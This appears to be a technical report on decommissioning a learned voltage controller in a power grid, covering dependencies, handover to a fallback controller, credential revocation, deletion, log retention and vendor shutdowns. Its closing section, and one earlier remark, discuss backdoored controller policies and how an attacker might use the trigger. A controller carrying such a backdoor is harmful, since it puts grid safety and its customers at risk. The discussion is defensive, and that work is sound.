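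Security chiefs were more confident. All those who answered expected the plant to keep running if the company's office systems were fully compromised, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls and 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems. SANS warns that this group was small. The two groups also answered different questions, and losing the office network is less serious than losing central control. The gap still matters because frontline engineers and operators must take part in only 58% of the exercises that these leaders described.

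Losing one learned controller is also a much smaller problem than the one in the survey. If a conventional fallback controller works, operators may not need to do anything by hand. If operators are the fallback, they have much more to do. At Yokkaichi, they used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, or about 192 rounds in 48 hours. Experienced staff did this for years on ordinary shifts, but a crew that has watched an automatic system since 2022 may need extra people and practice.

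Real disruptions can last much longer than two days. The SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) found that companies detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours, but that recovery often stalled for weeks. The longest shutdown in the 2026 SANS survey lasted a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

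Practice seems to speed recovery. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and fully include control systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and those that rehearse may also have more money and better equipment, so testing may account for only part of the difference.

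SANS recommends rehearsing with the operators who would run the plant by hand. For a learned controller, the rehearsal should start with the alarm and include the disconnection, because staff find out in those first minutes whether the off switch works, whether they can still see the voltage, and whether the fallback controller starts. The owner should hold the first rehearsal at light load, with the learned controller ready to take back control. A second rehearsal should last through at least one change of shift, since a different crew may have to keep the process running overnight.

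## Retiring the controller

Retiring a learned controller is both a safety and a security operation. People come to rely on a controller that runs well, and the process may need it by the time the owner wants to remove it. Even a plant that can run without the controller for a night may be unable to do so for a year. The controller's accounts, network connections and copies also stay usable until someone closes or destroys them.

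Suppose the line's voltage stayed between 0.96 and 1.04 by itself when the owner installed the voltage controller. The controller then held the voltage so close to 1.00 that the owner connected more customers and removed an old capacitor bank, which had supplied a fixed amount of reactive power. These changes made the line depend on a learned controller, though nobody had decided that it should. Switching the controller off would have been harmless in the first year, but on a busy evening it would now drop the voltage to 0.93, which is outside the allowed band.

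### What the codes require

The life cycle in CISA's guidance ends with operation and maintenance, but two of CISA's recommendations help at retirement. It tells owners to keep an inventory of the components that rely on an AI system, and to make sure their safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

The last of the five phases in the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), "secure end of life", has two requirements. A company that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must involve data custodians, who control access to the data and protect its integrity, and securely dispose of these assets. A company that decommissions a model or system must also involve the custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". The government added the end-of-life principle after a consultation.

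ETSI repeats both requirements almost word for word in EN 304 223 (December 2025), the successor to TS 104 223. WiredGov reports that the UK will update its code to match.

Both documents treat retirement mainly as the disposal of data. They call for an inventory that covers interdependencies and recommend being able to restore a known good state. However, their end-of-life rules don't cover handing a running process to another controller. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies the code to a chatbot, a fraud detector and two language-model products, none of which controls equipment.

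Ireland's guidance for public bodies, NCSC-IE's *Secure AI Adoption 2026* (2026), also includes an end-of-life phase. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* covers shutting down the entire production system, which it distinguishes from retiring a model or dataset. This broader scope suits a controller better, because the model file is only a small part of what the owner has to remove.

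The steps below are advice based on general guidance and ordinary engineering, because it is unclear whether anyone has documented the retirement of a learned controller from a grid, waterworks or process plant.

### Finding what depends on the controller

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants owners to consider decommissioning when they buy an asset. According to Greenberg's *NCSC Issues New Decommissioning Guidance for Digital Assets*, a decommissioning plan should begin with finding and valuing the assets involved.

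For the voltage controller, the owner can find the most important dependence without switching anything off. If the line is at voltage V while the device supplies Q Mvar, it would be at

V − 0.02Q

without the device. A reading of 0.97 with 2 Mvar gives 0.93. Repeating this for a year of records shows in which hours the line would leave its band, and the replacement has to work in those hours. The calculation needs a recent measurement of the 0.02, since the line may have changed.

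Other kinds of dependence are harder to see:

- Operators may have lost the skill to control the voltage by hand.
- A neighbouring policy may have learned its behaviour while this one was active, as in the frequency controllers that Dini and colleagues trained together. Its approval may then lapse too.
- An anomaly detector that learned what normal voltages look like under the old controller may raise false alarms under the new one.
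- An operator's screen may fetch its data through the policy's account and go blank when someone closes that account.

### Proving the replacement under load

Suppose the replacement is a simple proportional rule that supplies 0.25 Mvar for every 0.01 by which the voltage is below 1.00. If the line would be at V₀ without support, the voltage settles where

V = V₀ + 0.5(1 − V), or V = (V₀ + 0.5) / 1.5.

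On a quiet night, V₀ might be 0.99, and the rule brings the voltage to 0.993, which looks good. On a busy evening, it raises the voltage from 0.93 to 0.953, just inside the band. On the coldest evening of the year, V₀ might be 0.92, and the rule raises the voltage only to 0.947, below the limit. The old policy would have supplied 2 Mvar and kept the voltage at 0.96.

If the rule acts in steps, doubling its response to solve this makes the voltage swing between 0.92 and 1.00 instead of settling at 0.96 as expected. Engineers therefore have to test each adjustment again.

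Rather than wait for the coldest evening, they can lower the voltage slightly on an ordinary day at the transformer that feeds the line, with the learned controller ready to take over again. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can cover conditions too risky to create on the real line.

### Handing over control, with a way back

The replacement controller should start from the device's present output. If the device is supplying 2 Mvar at handover and the replacement starts from zero, the voltage drops from 0.97 to 0.93 until the replacement catches up. The level 1 unit should also accept commands from only one controller at a time. If two controllers each respond to a reading of 0.96 by adding 2 Mvar, the voltage rises to 1.04.

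NCSC's *Decommissioning assets* advises owners to test the rollback plan, or at least its key parts, before they start. It also tells them to back up everything the plan needs, including configuration data, firewall rules and network diagrams. For the voltage controller, operators could practise returning control to the old policy when load is light.

A successful handover in April is weak evidence that the replacement will work in January, so the owner should probably keep the old policy restorable through the first winter. However, an intruder could use the same files and connections that operators would need to restore it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the policy's computer switched off and its accounts disabled, and to require two people to restore them. If restoring them takes an hour, the replacement needs its own fallback for that hour.

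### Closing accounts and connections

Once the owner no longer needs the option of restoring the policy, it can permanently revoke the policy's access. Lotto and colleagues recommend that decommissioning update a device's identity, security status and authority consistently. Otherwise, the asset list may show the controller as removed while the level 1 unit still accepts commands signed with its certificate. Anyone who recovers that certificate from a discarded computer could change the voltage, and staff may no longer be monitoring the account.

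The things to close include the policy's accounts and certificates, the vendor's remote access, firewall openings, data exports, and any keys in the training programs. Staff should then try each one to confirm that it no longer works.

A retired policy file's digital signature can remain valid, so a computer that checks only the signature would install the file again. The owner can prevent this by keeping a list of retired files' hashes and having the computer reject any file whose hash is on it.

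### What deletion achieves

Copies of the policy may remain in backups, on test systems, on engineers' laptops and with the vendor. The owner can destroy its own copies but usually can't verify that the vendor has deleted the others, so the contract should set a deadline for deletion and require written confirmation. If every copy is encrypted, destroying all copies of the key makes the files unreadable, including those on old backup tapes that are hard to edit.

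Deleting the training records doesn't remove what the policy learned from them, such as how strongly each Mvar moves the line's voltage. An owner who wants that information gone has to delete the policy as well as the records. The UK code's decommissioning rule mentions data and configuration details but not model weights. However, the principle's title refers to "model disposal", and the UK government's fraud-detection example includes the weights.

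Derived models make deletion harder. If a vendor adapted the policy for 40 other sites and also made a compressed copy of each version, deleting the original leaves 80 files that may retain traces of the first owner's data, or a backdoor. ETSI says its rule on transfers is meant to prevent security issues from spreading from one AI system to another. A bill of materials that names each model's predecessors would help the vendor find these files. But the vendor has little reason to delete policies that other customers are using, so the owner should agree with the vendor on how its data may be reused before handing the data over.

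### Records that investigators need

Deletion can also destroy evidence. Suppose the voltage reached 1.06 one evening while the controller was still in service, and an investigator wants to know why. The logs show that the policy received a reading of 0.97 and the device received an order for 1.5 Mvar more. The investigator runs the saved policy on 0.97 and gets the same order, so the policy behaved as trained and the sensor is the most likely cause. If the saved policy had returned an order for only 0.5 Mvar, the investigator would look for someone who had changed the order or replaced the policy. The investigator needs the policy file, its settings and the logs to tell these cases apart.

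The implementation guide is inconsistent about how long to keep logs. It recommends keeping them long enough to support investigations, with one year as the example for a chatbot, but it also recommends deleting all of the chatbot's conversation logs at decommissioning. Another example sets a six-month limit for a language model's logs, which looks too short for infrastructure. CERT Polska did not announce the second attack of December 2025 until August 2026, when an owner with a six-month limit would already have deleted the logs from the day of the attack.

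NCSC advises keeping backups for a period in case they are needed for a rollback or for legal or compliance reasons. For the voltage controller, the owner could keep one encrypted, offline archive with the policy, settings, logs and approval records. Opening it should require two people, and it should have a review date. The owner must delay deletion if a law requires the records or an accident investigator has asked for them. If the archive includes personal data, such as household meter readings, the owner may need legal advice on which parts it can keep.

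NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* also recommends collecting and sharing lessons at the end of a system's life. This would be especially useful for learned controllers, since there is little public experience of retiring them.

### When a vendor closes or support ends

The nearest public case is a supplier ending a product. Microsoft described Project Bonsai as a way to train AI by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then let it control real machines, and named SCG's chemicals business as a customer. In October 2023, Microsoft discontinued Bonsai and a simulation product called AirSim, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (2023). It isn't clear whether any plant had to retire a working controller as a result.

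Greener (2023) reported in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* on 25 October that AirSim would end by 15 December, about seven weeks later. An owner with that little notice could not give a replacement controller the six-month review that operators carried out at Yokkaichi, and would have to rely on a conventional fallback.

The effect of a closure depends on where the policy runs. A policy on a local computer can keep running without the vendor, but nobody can retrain it after the plant changes if the owner has no copy of the simulator. A policy in the vendor's cloud stops on the date the vendor chooses. Microsoft chose 1 October 2026 for Personalizer, a hosted reinforcement-learning service for software applications, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services*.

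A vendor that goes out of business can also create security problems. Its creditors may sell its models and customers' data, and a bankrupt company has little incentive to follow a voluntary code on transfers. Devices that still connect to the vendor's internet address could end up connecting to whoever buys that address next. Lotto and colleagues argue that owners must be able to withdraw trust from a device when nobody can confirm its origin or whether it is still supported. The voltage controller's owner could block outside connections and narrow the policy's limits while the replacement goes through testing.

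### When someone finds a backdoor

If a backdoor is found in the policy, the owner should withdraw the policy's authority before making a full list of what depends on it or telling many people, because an attacker who hears of the discovery may use the trigger while it still works. But if the fallback has never run under heavy load and the backdoor is found on a busy evening, tightly capping the policy's orders until the load falls may be safer than withdrawing its authority immediately.

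Operators also can't return to the backdoored policy if the fallback performs poorly, so they need a second conventional option, such as reducing load on the line.

Staff should save a sealed copy of the policy before wiping the computer that ran it. Investigators will need the copy to look for the trigger, and other owners can compare its hash with those of their own files. These owners may also need a list of the earlier models and datasets behind the policy, because a policy with a different hash could still be derived from the same model or dataset.
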